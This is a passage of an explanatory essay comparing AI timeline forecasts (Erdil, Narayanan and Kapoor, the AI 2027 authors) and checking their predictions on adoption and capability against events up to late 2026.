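Forecasters can also have long AI timelines without believing that AI is like electricity. Ege Erdil, who forecast AI at Epoch AI, comes from much the same circle as the people he disagrees with. *Disagreements on AGI timelines* is a conversation between him and Barnett, who thought their timelines were roughly the longest and shortest at Epoch. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. He noted that this is short by most people's standards, since economists such as William Nordhaus think it could take more than a century.

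He has three main reasons. He doesn't think any existing trend, if extended, reaches full automation in two or three years. He doubts that AI can set off an intelligence explosion by improving its own software without a matching increase in chips and other physical inputs. He also expects Moravec's paradox to slow down AI agents. According to the paradox, tasks that are easy for people, such as perceiving a room or moving around in it, are often hard for machines.

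Erdil therefore uses trends but doesn't simply extend them. He also helped develop GATE, an economic model that connects growth in computing power to automation. His disagreement with AI 2027 is mostly between two causal models, rather than between theory and base rates.

Erdil's economic forecast departs from the view of AI as a normal technology. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and Besiroglu reject an intelligence explosion but expect explosive economic growth once AI can do the work. The episode's subtitle refers to the economy doubling every year. In another discussion, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil gave a median date of about 2055 to 2060 for US growth above 5 percent, a decade or more after his date for remote work.

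| | When AI can do most human work | What happens to the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No date given; at least 50 years before people stop outperforming AI at many jobs | Gradual change over decades |
| Erdil | About 2045 for remote work | Explosive growth, after a long wait |
| AI 2027 authors | Probably within a decade, as of 2025 | Explosive growth soon afterward |

Skeptics of short timelines can thus be skeptical for different reasons. Evidence that AI is improving quickly counts directly against Erdil's forecast, which depends on how long it takes to build capable machines. It counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view only if people also overcome the barriers to using those machines.

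### What would change their minds

In November 2025 both sides published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini organized it after a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

The AI 2027 authors first agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor to define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they can do, faster and more cheaply. The AI 2027 authors accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035,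 so all three thought the normal technology view had roughly even odds or worse of holding for the decade.

The statement is less specific about the near term. A reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, and the statement does not list any. Both sides thought AI might top nearly every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028 and still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029, so neither result would help decide between their theories. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same problem in 2021 when they tried to find something to bet on.

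The best early test is recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of making better AI. In a footnote to the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, the condition appeared in a keynote at a major machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, in which Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. Narayanan still argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But the guide had restated the thesis as holding even if AI improves itself, so the keynote's condition narrows it.

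### Adoption and capability in late 2026

| Forecast | About | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects take decades (April 2025) | Adoption | Fits so far, with no visible effect on overall growth or employment |
| People still do most jobs in early 2029 (joint statement) | Adoption | On course |
| AI may top most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 (joint statement) | Capability | Ahead on some tests; the best FrontierMath score reached 94% in September |
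| AI probably can't discover new science independently by early 2029 (joint statement) | Capability | Wrong if mathematics counts, since an AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem |
| The field is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement (September 2025) | Capability | Hard to maintain after METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research |

The forecasts about adoption have done well, but those about capability have not. Capability has advanced fastest in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that capabilities are rising. In May, they and several colleagues criticized Google's announcement that AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92 from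 a single prompt, because the prompt was thousands of lines long and Google hadn't released the code. But they said the project added to mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

The economy has changed much less. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, Thompson (2026) argued in May, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. Todd found much the same in October. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians in November that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable." The claim in that title is narrower than the 2025 essay's and easier to defend.

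Revenue is the exception. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue had more than tripled in 2026 by July, but it is still only about a third of one percent of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion, and some of it comes from abroad. So AI companies can grow faster than any electric utility ever did while national statistics barely change. If revenue kept tripling every year, which is not guaranteed, it would reach about 9 percent of today's US output in three years, and it would be hard to call adoption slow.

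The calm economic statistics only slightly favor Narayanan and Kapoor's view. AI 2027 also expected a fairly ordinary economy until strong AGI arrives, so an ordinary 2026 is about equally likely on both views. The statistics do count against anyone who expected today's models to have caused mass unemployment by now. The capability results are more informative, but only about capability. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their views, just as a disappointing model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic. That is consistent with their theory, but it leaves few observations that could count against it before the economy changes.

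Some recent critics think the dispute depends entirely on capability. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that if AI can do everything a person can do, but better, then it is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left. But a machine that could do a judge's or a pilot's job would still need permission to do it, and permission from a court or an airline regulator can take decades.

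Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption, so their argument about jobs doesn't apply to cyberattacks or biological weapons. For those, they argue separately that AI also helps defenders and that governments can invest in stronger defenses. Thompson, who largely accepts their view of the labor market, doubts that this will be enough. The disagreement is about whether hospitals, banks and governments can repair their weaknesses faster than attackers find them, and the history of how long factories took to benefit from electric motors can't settle it.
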